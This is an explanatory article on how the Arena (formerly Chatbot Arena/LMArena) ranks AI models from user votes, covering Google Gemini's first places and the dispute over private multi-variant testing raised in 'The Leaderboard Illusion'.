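# Google Gemini on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and the "Leaderboard Illusion" critique

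## How does the Arena turn votes into a ranking?

The Arena is a website that ranks AI models by its users' votes. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to compute a score for each model and publishes a leaderboard. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later took the name LMArena and became a company in April 2025. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, has repeatedly held first place on the leaderboard.

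In April 2025, a group led by researchers at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) that the Arena's practices favoured Google and a few other large providers. A provider is any company or laboratory whose models the site ranks. Whether the group is right depends on details of scoring and testing that casual visitors don't see.

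### One battle

The Arena collects votes through battles between two models. A user enters a prompt, which may be a casual question or a technical task, and the site shows two answers without naming the models. The site reveals the names after the user votes for one answer or declares a tie. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, according to Zhang's *LMArena*, a company profile from Contrary Research.

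Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, but users can ask a model who made it, so the Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity. It also screens for bots and limits the number of votes from one internet address. These defences are imperfect. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers worked out which model had written an answer and voted accordingly, though their own critique does not depend on vote-rigging.

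A vote records which answer a user preferred, not whether that answer was correct. The Arena's users also lean towards software developers, and in one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A company choosing a model to summarise insurance claims may have quite different priorities from these users.

### From wins to points

The obvious way to rank models would be to count how often each one wins. That would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents, and it would require every model to play every other. The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method common in sport and online gaming, which turns wins and losses between pairs into one strength number per competitor. If models i and j have strengths θᵢ and θⱼ, then

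P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win three battles out of four. It is easier to work with the logarithm of strength, β = ln θ, and the same formula then reads

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The Arena estimates the β values by finding the set that makes the recorded results of all the battles most probable. It originally used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts scores after each game, so the order of the games affects the final scores. The operators switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023.

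The last step is cosmetic. To get numbers that look like chess ratings, the Arena rescales the estimate:

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

The multiplier is about 174. The 1000 is only a convention, so a score means nothing alone and a difference between two scores means a great deal. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Smaller leads convert like this:

| Lead in Arena score | Expected share of battles won |
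|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 40 points | 55.7% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

These percentages exclude ties. A new model that tops the leaderboard by 10 points still loses almost half its battles against the runner-up.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided that a chain of battles against common opponents connects them. It assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C, whatever mix of prompts users send. It also assumes that the results used in the calculation are a fair sample of what each model can do. Much of the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* concerns this second assumption, because a provider that tests several models and publishes only the best result is not supplying a fair sample.

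### Noise and ties

Even a perfectly fair set of votes is only a sample, and another few thousand users would have produced a slightly different score. Singh and colleagues give a convenient approximation for the size of this error. One vote between two equally strong models carries a fixed amount of statistical information about the difference between them (0.25, in the standard measure), which gives the estimate of β a standard error of 2/√n after n votes. Multiplying by 174 puts that on the Arena's scale:

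standard error ≈ 347 / √n points

After 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points. Halving it takes four times as many votes. The formula slightly understates the error, because a lopsided battle provides less information than an even one.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so a model with 3,000 votes and a score of 1400 has an interval of roughly 1388 to 1412. The gap between two models is less certain than either score, because it includes the error in both. If each model has 3,000 votes, the standard error of the gap is about 9 points, and the gap has to reach about 18 points before chance is unlikely to explain it.

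A model's rank on the leaderboard is one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it. Overlapping confidence intervals don't settle which of two models is better, so two models a few points apart can share a rank. Several models can also be first at once, so a model reported as the sole winner may be tied with others. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place on 4 March 2025.

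### What style control removes

Voters reward presentation as well as content, so a long answer with headings, bullet points and bold type tends to get more votes than a plain one that makes the same points. A provider can train a model to write that way without making it more capable. The Arena's operators introduced style control in August 2024 to separate the effect of presentation from that of content.

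The adjustment adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that it accounts for differences in the length and amount of formatting of two models' answers as well as the difference in the models' strength. The calculation uses all the battles to estimate how many votes extra length or formatting wins, attributes those votes to style, and bases each model's adjusted strength on the rest.

Suppose one model beats another in 60% of battles, a lead of about 70 points, and its answers are always much longer. If the data show that the extra length alone would win 55% of battles between otherwise equal models, length accounts for about 35 of those points and the adjusted lead is the remaining 35.

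This correction is useful but rough. It covers only the features that the operators measure, so a model can still gain from flattery or a chatty tone. It can also overcorrect, since some long answers win because the extra detail is good. One model can also have two scores and two ranks from the same votes, with and without the correction, so a claim of first place is incomplete unless it specifies the ranking.

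### Testing a model before its release

In private testing, a provider gives the Arena access to an unreleased model under a codename. The model appears in battles like any other, but after voting, users see the codename instead of the product name. OpenAI, for instance, tested GPT-5 as "summit". The public leaderboard does not show the model's score during the test.

Providers often enter more than one variant of a model at a time. Near the end of development, a provider typically has several versions that differ in their final stage of training, each a bit better at some tasks than at others, and it uses Arena votes to help choose among them. It releases the version it prefers, the Arena lists that version under its public name, and the scores of the others stay unpublished. If the provider simply picks the top scorer, this amounts to best-of-N selection, which means testing N variants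 and publishing the best. Private pre-release testing is routine on the Arena. Zhang counts more than 300 such tests by April 2025, compared with about 400 public models.

In its 2025 reply to Singh and colleagues, the Arena pointed to a policy on unreleased models that it had published on 1 March 2024. As the operators describe it, any provider could submit as many public and private variants as it liked, if the site had capacity, and the Arena would publish results only for publicly available models. A privately tested model appeared on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of the test, so the votes that led a provider to choose a variant could also count toward that variant's first public score.

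Singh and colleagues call the practice an unstated policy. Cohere's researchers learned that some providers were testing several variants at once only after they asked the operators, in November 2024, why one of Cohere's own models was appearing in so few battles. The operators reply that nothing was secret. Their case is stronger than the critics' on pre-release testing in general, because a public policy had covered it for a year. They are less convincing on multiple variants. In the same reply, they promise that a future version of the policy will "explicitly state" that all providers may test several, which suggests that the existing version left room for doubt. If only some providers knew this was allowed, access was hardly equal, even if the operators would have granted it to anyone who asked.

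### From Berkeley project to company

The Arena grew out of LMSYS, a collaboration between researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and two other universities. Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, then doctoral students at Berkeley, started it in spring 2023 with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had co-founded the software company Databricks. Both students had also done research at Google, Angelopoulos at its DeepMind lab. The site moved to its own address under the name LMArena in September 2024. The founders turned it into a company in April 2025, the month *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out, and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026.

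As an academic project, the Arena relied on volunteers, university money and sponsors, including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed. In May 2025, investors put in $100 million at a valuation of $600 million. The company, LMArena, promised when it announced the round that the site would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space".

The company behind the Arena has said that it earns its revenue from evaluation services for AI laboratories, whose models it ranks, and other enterprises. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that tests a developer's models with feedback from the Arena's users. Customers get the results and samples of the underlying feedback data (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company has also said that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to refine their models (Pulse 2.0, *LMArena*), but that statement does not give the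 amount Google pays.

The Arena's annualised revenue had reached $30 million by December 2025. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By October, annualised revenue had passed $100 million and the company had raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The audience also grew. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, puts it at 10 million visitors a month in June 2026, with 82 million votes cast since the Arena launched.

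Zhang sees a conflict of interest here, and it is hard to disagree. The Arena sells services to companies whose models it ranks, so it has a reason to keep the biggest ones happy, whether or not it acts on that. But the private tests that Singh and colleagues counted took place between January and March 2025, before the company existed and about half a year before it had a product to sell. If the Arena favoured large providers then, revenue from AI Evaluations was not the motive.

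Providers have good reasons to want first place. They quote their rankings in press releases as outside proof of quality, and developers and laboratories consult the leaderboard before releases and product decisions, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Businesses that buy AI have a growing number of models to choose from and little time to test them all, so a single public number influences their choices. The leaderboard also gives journalists a simple answer to who is ahead, which is rare in this field. Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* sends readers there to find out who is up and who is down. Investors have a stake in the leaderboard's reputation too. Felicis, a venture capital firm that co-led the January 2026 funding round, describes the Arena as the signal that laboratories, enterprises and consumers regard as most reliable, and the value of Felicis's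 stake in the Arena depends on that belief.

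## How often has Gemini ranked first, and what did Google test in private?

Gemini models have taken first place in the Arena's text ranking at least six times since August 2024, and Google held the top three places in November 2026. Other providers have overtaken them in between, sometimes by several places. Much less is known about Google's private testing, and most of the evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who found ten unreleased Google models in Arena battles during the first three months of 2025.

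### First places since 2024

Google's best model ranked fourth in July 2024, behind two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), in which the Japanese bank MUFG reprints the Arena's top five for each July since 2023. The next month an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-4o and took first place. Google had never led the Arena before, according to Cointelegraph's *Google’s new Gemini AI model dominates benchmarks, beats GPT-4o and Claude-3*. Two more experimental versions, Exp-1114 and Exp-1121, led in November.

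Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and it also reached first place. By July it ranked ahead of its own preview version, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3, in that order. The Arena added Gemini 3 Pro to its text, vision and web development rankings on 18 November 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The model led all three when DeepLearning.AI published *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*.

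The title's caution was justified, though Gemini's lead lasted into the new year. BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* gives early-2026 scores of 1489 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1477 for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking. BestHub is not a careful source, since its list ranks Grok second but the text directly below gives Gemini 3 models the top three places. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026) shows that by 8 April two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were ahead of Google's highest-ranked model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was third. In July no Gemini model was in the top five.

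Google recovered with Gemini 4. The first version, Argon, entered the text ranking on 30 September 2026, and Carbon and Neon followed. In the Arena's 18 November ranking, Carbon had 1526 points, Argon 1521 and Neon 1518, with Meta's Muse Wonder next on 1511. Four days later, Neon and Muse Wonder were tied on 1512, although the Arena was now listing Neon at a different reasoning setting.

| Date | Gemini model in first place | Arena score | Lead over next provider | Source |
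|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 1.5 Pro Experimental | – | – | Cointelegraph |
| 14 November 2024 | Exp-1114 | – | – | Singh and colleagues |
| 21 November 2024 | Exp-1121 | – | – | Singh and colleagues |
| July 2025 | 2.5 Pro | – | – | MUFG |
| November 2025 | 3 Pro | – | – | *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* |
| Early 2026 | 3 Pro | 1489 | 12 (xAI) | BestHub |
| 18 November 2026 | 4 Carbon | 1526 | 15 (Meta) | Arena |
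| 22 November 2026 | 4 Carbon | 1527 | 15 (Meta) | Arena |

A dash means the source gives a rank but no score. The leads are more informative than the scores because the Arena has changed its data and calculations over the period. In May 2026, for example, it began counting votes from a new kind of battle, in which it interrupts some one-model chats with a choice between two models. It warned that this could shift existing scores slightly.

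A 15-point lead means Carbon should win about 52% of its decided battles against Muse Wonder, a difference few users would notice. The lead is probably real, though. Each model needs about 4,300 votes for a gap of that size to be statistically clear. The Arena's vote total rose by about 50,000 between the two November rankings, or about 12,600 a day, so a model in a tenth of all battles would collect 4,300 votes in under four days.

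First place also doesn't last. By 22 November 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had fallen from first place a year earlier to 24th out of 427 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95th.

### The week of 14 to 21 November 2024

Google took first place with Exp-1114 on 14 November 2024. OpenAI replaced it on 20 November with a new version of ChatGPT-4o, and Google retook first place the next day with Exp-1121. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of parallel private testing. They argue that developing and testing a model takes time, so one provider is unlikely to take the lead twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once.

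This is weaker than it sounds, because Exp-1121 may have differed from Exp-1114 only in the final stage of training. Google was also publishing experimental versions rapidly that winter. The public models the researchers encountered on the Arena include Gemini versions with the dates 6 December, 19 December, 21 January, 5 February and 25 March in their names.

By a rough estimate, Google could have begun testing Exp-1121 after publishing Exp-1114 and still had a score by 21 November. The Arena required a privately tested model to receive 2,000 votes before it appeared on the leaderboard. The site collected about three million votes in its first two years, or about 4,100 a day. At that rate, a model in 7% of battles would reach 2,000 votes in a week.

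Google is much less likely to have begun testing Exp-1121 after OpenAI took the lead. To collect 2,000 votes in one day, the model would have had to appear in nearly half of all battles at the average rate, or about a quarter if traffic that week was twice the average. Exp-1121 was therefore probably already in private testing on 20 November, while Exp-1114 was on the public leaderboard.

Privately testing a single successor would explain these dates, and Google published the scores of both versions, so the dates don't show best-of-N selection. Google may have tested and dropped other versions that week, but Singh and colleagues only began collecting battles in January 2025, so their data can't show whether it did.

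Exp-1114 also fell from first to fourth under style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, so some of its advantage with voters came from presentation. The drop in rank does not measure how much, because a few points can separate first from fourth when the leading models are close.

The same explanation is less likely for Google's more recent first places. In August 2025 the Arena announced that its search ranking would use the ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation by default, because style affected search differently from chat. This implies that the text ranking already applied style control by default. If so, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 ranked first with style control applied.

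### Ten Google codenames

To find out which companies were testing which models, Singh and colleagues wrote a program that used the Arena as a visitor would. It ran 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. In most of them, it first asked both models a version of "Who are you?" and sometimes also asked who had trained them. It then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The program saved the models' answers and the names the site revealed after the vote.

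The identity question also kept the researchers' votes out of the ranking, because the Arena discards such battles.

When a codename consistently claimed the same maker, the researchers assigned it to that provider. They attributed ten to Google, more than to any other provider except Meta, which had 27:

| Codename | Replies that revealed the maker |
|---|---|
| enigma | 220 |
| gemini-test | 219 |
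| goblin | 170 |
| phantom | 100 |
| gremlin | 94 |
| specter | 67 |
| centaur | 58 |
| zizou-10 | 47 |
| moonhowler | 6 |
| nebula | 4 |

Nine of the ten identified themselves as a large language model trained by Google. The exception, zizou-10, identified itself as Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The researchers count it as a test of Gemma 3 but do not match any of the other nine to a particular release.

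Asking a model who made it is a sensible method, but the answer can be wrong. In the researchers' data, a system called p2l-router-7b answered 14 times that Google had trained it. It belonged to the Arena's operators, who were using it in a research project, and the researchers assigned it to the operators. Five related routers identified themselves as ChatGPT. Without outside knowledge of that project, the researchers would have put Google's total at eleven.

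A similar mistake is possible among the ten, but more likely for some than for others. The name gemini-test includes the model's name, and more than 200 consistent replies are strong evidence for the attribution of enigma. The attribution of nebula is based on four replies. Two codenames could also refer to the same model, in which case Google was testing fewer than ten variants.

The count of ten could also be too low. The researchers could not attribute 14 codenames, including kiwi, pegasus and pineapple, to any provider, and some of these may have been Google's. Their program collected only a small sample of battles, so it could miss a model that appeared rarely or briefly. It also failed to record some replies. The researchers invited providers to correct any wrong attributions.

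Even if ten is exactly right, Google may have been testing candidates for several releases rather than choosing the best of ten for one, because it had several launches in or around those three months. Judging by the dates in its public model names, it released a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 21 January, versions of Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash-Lite on 5 February, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. Gemma 3 came out in the same period. If the nine codenames other than zizou-10 were spread evenly over the four Gemini releases, each release would have had two or three.

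Google may not have spread its variants evenly across launches. It may have tested six variants of one model and one of another, and some codenames may have belonged to models that it released later or never released. The number per launch is unknown for Google, but it matters because the advantage from best-of-N selection depends on how many variants compete for the same place. Meta's case is clearer because the researchers found its 27 variants in the run-up to a single launch, Llama 4.

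Google has probably continued to test in private since then. Gemini 3 Pro entered the Arena's rankings on the day Google released it, which is hard to explain unless it had already been collecting votes. The same seems true of two 2026 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They joined the Arena's text ranking on 13 August and 2 September, the same dates given for them by ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize also dates to 2 September, took nine days to appear in the ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 took three.

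These dates don't show how many variants Google tested or how it chose between them. Since September 2025, the Arena has labelled the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the public release.

### Google's response

A researcher at Google DeepMind objected to the paper's figures soon after publication, saying the Gemma team had sent the Arena only one model before release. TechCrunch reported the objection and later clarified that the researcher did not dispute the total of ten. The two accounts are compatible because Singh and colleagues attribute only zizou-10 to Gemma and count the rest as Gemini.

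Google had not commented when TechCrunch published its report, and it does not appear to have given its own count since. The researcher's reply answers only a small part of the question. It leaves open how many variants of each Gemini model Google tested, which of them it released, and how much their Arena scores influenced the choice, all of which Google could answer from its own records.

Without those answers, it is unclear whether Google simply published the highest-scoring variant. The scores may well have influenced its choice, since learning what users prefer is the main reason to run such a test, but a provider may also prefer a version for its cost, speed, safety or performance on the provider's own tests.

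### Is Gemini as strong elsewhere?

If Gemini ranked first mainly because Google used the Arena skilfully, its models should do noticeably worse on tests that work differently. Andrej Karpathy, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, raised this possibility in April 2025. The Decoder reported that he had become "a bit suspicious" of the Arena after a Gemini model ranked first and "way above the second best" but did not perform that well when he used it.

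Karpathy is an experienced judge, so his remark deserves some weight, but it is one person's impression of one model, which The Decoder does not identify. He may also have been using the model for different work than the average Arena visitor does.

Google did better in tests from the following months. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that runs its own comparisons of AI models, found that the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro led across a range of tests. It also placed Google level with OpenAI at the frontier of language models. These results agree with Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place on the Arena in July, and private testing on the Arena does not easily explain that agreement.

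Gemini 3 Pro's results were more mixed. AutoBench, which uses AI models to generate questions and rank the answers, placed it third among 33 models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 first. According to AutoBench, Gemini 3 Pro was also dominating almost every outside academic benchmark. Third place is a good result, and AI judges have biases of their own, so the ranking is weak evidence that the Arena had overrated the model.

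Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* also reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have the two highest chess ratings among the AI models that play on Kaggle, a platform Google owns. A chess game has an objective winner, so a model cannot win through charm or formatting. But Google chose which result to publicise, and skill at chess is weak evidence of how well a chatbot does most of what people ask of it.

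The sharpest disagreement between the Arena and another test comes from 2026. On 22 November, Gemini 3.8 Flash was 11th in the Arena's text ranking and no OpenAI model was in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had been in the ranking since September. GPT-6 did better on ARC Prize's three sets of puzzles. Both models scored 98.5% on the first set, but GPT-6 led by 95.0% to 89.2% on the second and by almost 100% to 35% on the third.

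Flash is Google's cheaper line, and these results predate Carbon, Argon and Neon, so they do not cover the models that now lead the Arena. They also do not show that Google gamed the votes. The Arena describes its text ranking as a guide to the best model for "everyday chat", and a model can be pleasant and useful in conversation while struggling with unfamiliar kinds of puzzles. In this case, the Arena's order would still badly mislead someone choosing a model for difficult reasoning.

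## How much can private testing raise a score?

Private testing can raise a model's Arena score in two ways. A provider that enters several variants can publish the one that got the luckiest votes, or find the one that voters really like best. With ten variants and 3,000 votes each, luck adds at most about 10 points, and it fades as new votes arrive. A better-liked variant can add several times as much, and that gain lasts. Singh and colleagues count both gains as bias, while the Arena's operators count only the luck, which explains much of their disagreement.

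### A competitor's study

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, including all three corresponding authors. Cohere competes with Google, OpenAI and Meta for customers, so it gains if buyers trust the leaderboard less. The other five came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that also has models on the Arena. The paper discloses Cohere's involvement in the leaderboard, and anyone can check the paper's mathematics.

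The study grew out of Cohere's November 2024 inquiry to the operators, who published a policy the next month promising a consistent sampling rate. The researchers kept noticing uneven sampling and many codenames, so they investigated systematically. Their data cover 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers.

Those totals are of little use for studying private testing, because the Arena removes private battles from the data it releases. The researchers gathered their evidence on codenames from battles they ran themselves, and they never saw the scores of other companies' private variants. They estimated the gain using probability theory, a simulation and a live test with Cohere's own models.

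### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose a provider enters ten identical copies of a model under ten codenames. Different users test each copy with different prompts, so the ten scores differ a little by chance. The copy with the highest score is no better than the others, but it was probably tested by the users most inclined to favor it. If the provider publishes only that score, the model's leaderboard score will be too high.

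The proof is short. Let F(x) be the probability that one variant's measured score is no higher than x. If N variants have independent scores from the same distribution, the highest is no higher than x only when all N are, which has probability F(x)ᴺ. The average gain from publishing the highest score instead of one at random is then

gain = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)ᴺ] dx

A number between 0 and 1 gets smaller when raised to a power greater than 1, so the gain is positive whenever there are at least two variants and their scores vary.

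Its size depends on how much the scores vary. For identical variants, the only variation is the sampling noise in the votes, which has a standard deviation of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If the noise follows a bell curve, the exact expected gain is that figure times a constant that grows slowly with N: 0.85 for three variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Singh and colleagues use a simpler approximation, 6.3 × √(2 ln N), which is always too high:

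| Identical variants tested | Exact expected gain | The paper's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 16 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 18 points |

"The Leaderboard Illusion" puts the gain from luck at 17.7 points for fifty variants. In their reply, the Arena's operators put it at about 11 points for the same number of tests and votes, a difference of less than seven points.

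An independent estimate is close to both. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, resampled 4,676 Arena battles to estimate how much a provider would gain by publishing the best of 27 variants. The projected gain is 10 points at 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the leaderboard, and 45 points at a median of 163 votes per model. The paper discloses that Messing had accepted a job at Google DeepMind, but the noise formula also predicts roughly the same 10-point gain.

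Ten points is a small difference in quality but can move a model several places. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Arena's first-ranked model won 58% of its battles against the 20th, which implies a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place on average. It also reports that the Arena was not awarding tied ranks in March 2026, as it had a year earlier, so a lead well within the margin of error could decide a place.

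Hays and colleagues then simulated the effect of adding one to five copies of a model to the Arena. They treated the published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, generated artificial votes and recorded the best rank that any copy reached. Some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. The effect was larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer. Every copy was public, so the simulation measures the benefit of extra chances without any added benefit from hiding poor results.

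A new leader's score is likely to be slightly too high even if nobody tests in private. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting any set of models by score favours those whose errors happened to raise their scores, even when each model has been tested only once. Private testing adds to this effect.

### How much of the gain is luck?

Providers rarely test identical copies. Their variants differ in training, and users may really prefer some to others. Singh and colleagues allow for this by adding a second source of variation, the spread in the variants' true strengths:

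total variance = (true spread)² + (noise)²

If the true spread is 20 points, the paper's example value, and the noise is 6.3 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 21 points. The best of ten will then score on average 32 points above the family's mean. The true spread accounts for 91% of the variance, so about 29 of those points reflect a real difference in what voters prefer and about 3 are luck.

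Singh and colleagues call all 32 points bias and point out that most of them would remain even with unlimited votes. The operators reply that a lasting gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model.

The operators are right that if users prefer the chosen variant by 29 points, a published score that includes those points is accurate. But the critics have a point about comparisons between providers, where the 29 points are unfair only if the other provider lacked the same chance to choose. Suppose provider A's variants average 1200 and provider B's average 1210, with the same spread. A tests ten and releases one that scores about 1232, while B picks one without Arena votes and gets about 1210. Voters do prefer A's released model, but B might have overtaken it if B had also been able to test ten variants and choose among them.

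Points gained through private testing reflect what Arena users like. The variant that scores highest on the Arena may be worse at other work, so a real gain in Arena score doesn't necessarily mean the model is better overall.

### What new votes do

Once the highest-scoring variant has been chosen, the part of its score due to luck shrinks as new votes come in, because those votes aren't biased in its favour. Suppose ten identical variants get 3,000 votes each and the highest score is 10 points too high. After another 3,000 votes, that variant's combined score is about 5 points too high, and after 27,000 new votes in total, it is 1 point too high. A model in a tenth of all battles would collect 27,000 votes in about three weeks at the Arena's November 2026 traffic, but would have needed more than two months at the site's average traffic up to spring 2025.

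The operators' claim that the bias "quickly goes to zero" was optimistic in 2025 and is fairer now. The claim also matters less than it seems, because providers announce a first place when the model is released, which is when luck inflates the score most. If the best of ten identical variants had received a first public score based only on the 2,000 private votes then required, that score would have been about 12 points too high on average.

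Hays and colleagues suggest leaving the private votes out of the public score. The provider could still use those votes to choose a variant, but luck in them would no longer raise the chosen variant's public score. Choosing a variant that voters really prefer would still raise it.

### The 100-point claim

Singh and colleagues simulated private testing by drawing the true scores of up to 50 variants from a bell curve centred on 1200 and taking the highest. They averaged the result over 100 runs for each number of variants and reported that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The Arena's operators objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the curve arbitrarily and that the result had nothing to do with the Arena's data.

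The objection is sound. For the best of ten variants to score 100 points above their average, the scores need a standard deviation of about 65 points. The best and worst variants would then typically be 200 points apart, and the best would win three out of four battles against the worst. "The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a provider's final candidates as similar in overall performance, which is hard to reconcile with a 200-point gap.

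The revised paper's main text still gives a gain of 100 points from testing ten variants, but an appendix gives 50 points from testing 20. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points among them, and with that spread, testing ten would produce a gain of only about 41 points. Most of that gain would come from real differences between the variants rather than luck.

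The paper appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference abstract still includes the argument that choosing the best score biases the ranking, but it gives no figure for the gain and no longer names the providers. In their slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues illustrate the argument with a different simulation, in which only one of two providers tests several variants. The text of the slides does not include the 100-point claim.

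### The live test

In March 2025 the researchers tried the strategy on the Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's smaller models, without telling the operators they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release based on Cohere's own tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

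The operators complained that the researchers had left out the error ranges. In their reply, the operators listed the identical copies' scores as 1069, plus or minus 27 points, and 1054, with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. These ranges overlap widely. Such large margins also suggest that the copies had only about 600 and 1,200 votes, far fewer than the 3,000 used in the calculations above.

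Two identical models with so few votes will typically end up about 14 points apart, so a gap of 15 or 17 is not surprising. The gap is weak evidence that the Arena's scores are unreliable, but it illustrates the researchers' argument, because a provider that could publish only the 1069 score would have benefited from ordinary noise. The operators' margin of error describes how far one score may be from its true value and does not account for a provider picking the higher of two.

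The 38-point gap between the 32B variants is slightly more than two standard errors if their margins of error were similar to those of the smaller models, so users probably did prefer one variant. This supports the idea that choosing between different variants raises a score by more than luck alone would. But it is a single pair, and Cohere picked it for an experiment meant to show a benefit.

### Meta and Llama 4

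Meta is the clearest case of large-scale private testing. Singh and colleagues found 27 Meta variants in ordinary text battles before the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, and 16 more on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Meta then published one model, which entered the ranking in second place.

If 27 identical variants each received 3,000 votes, luck alone would put the highest score about 13 points above their true score. If the variants' true scores instead had a spread of 20 points, the highest score would be about 42 points above the average, and 38 of those points would reflect a real difference in quality. Nobody outside Meta knows the actual spread, or how many of its 27 variants were candidates for the model that reached second place.

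Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examine how many hidden variants a published lead can withstand, using Meta's 27 variants as their reference case. Variants of one model tend to get the same test questions right and wrong, so 27 of them provide fewer than 27 independent chances at a high score. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants required the same standard of proof as 5 to 19 independent ones. The reduction is probably smaller on the Arena, where each variant meets different users and prompts, so chance affects each score mostly independently.

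Their main audit covers the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. Of 394 leads over the next-ranked competitor, 391 were too small to be statistically clear even without any hidden testing. By their simplest calculation, the top model's lead on the older version of that leaderboard would stay statistically clear with up to 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27. Their method also assumes that the provider decided on its variants in advance, so it does not apply if Meta used early votes to train later ones.

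Llama 4 raised a second problem, unrelated to luck. The version that Meta entered on the Arena differed from the one it released to the public, so a developer who chose the model for its rank got a different version. More votes would not have fixed this, because they would only have made the unreleased version's score more precise. Singh and colleagues mention the mismatch only briefly, as a sign that the Arena did not guarantee that the two versions matched, and they report nothing similar about Google.

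### Could every provider do this?

Singh and colleagues argue that only a few favoured providers knew they could test several variants. They found no private models from academic laboratories, seven from Amazon and one from the start-up Reka, both far fewer than Meta. Cohere had never tested privately before the study.

The operators answer that testing was open to all and that large companies submit more models because they build more. They also say they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

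The nine models show that Cohere could use private testing once it knew about it, but they don't show what it knew before it asked. The reply's comparisons with OpenAI and xAI are also convenient, since it gives no figures for Meta or Google. Still, Reka and the Chinese company StepFun each had a model in private testing, so access was not limited to the largest companies. Academic groups may also have little reason to hide a model before publishing it. The evidence supports unequal use of private testing and probably unequal knowledge of it, but it does not show that the operators turned anyone away.

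Google's ten codenames therefore do not prove that it had special permission. Testing that many variants may still have given it an advantage over providers that did not know they could do the same, and each extra variant also gave Google more user data.

### Publishing every score

Singh and colleagues want the Arena to permanently publish the score of every variant, including those a provider doesn't release. They also propose a public limit, such as three variants per provider at a time. With three identical variants instead of ten, luck would add 5 points instead of 10. But a provider could easily get around a limit on simultaneous tests by testing three variants and then another three. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest a limit for each launch, which would prevent this.

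Full publication would let readers see how many attempts a company made before reaching first place and discount the result accordingly. It would also reveal how unannounced products performed, and some companies would probably stop testing on the Arena. The operators did not accept the proposal. In their reply, they kept to the existing policy of publishing only public models' scores and did not mention a fixed cap on variants.

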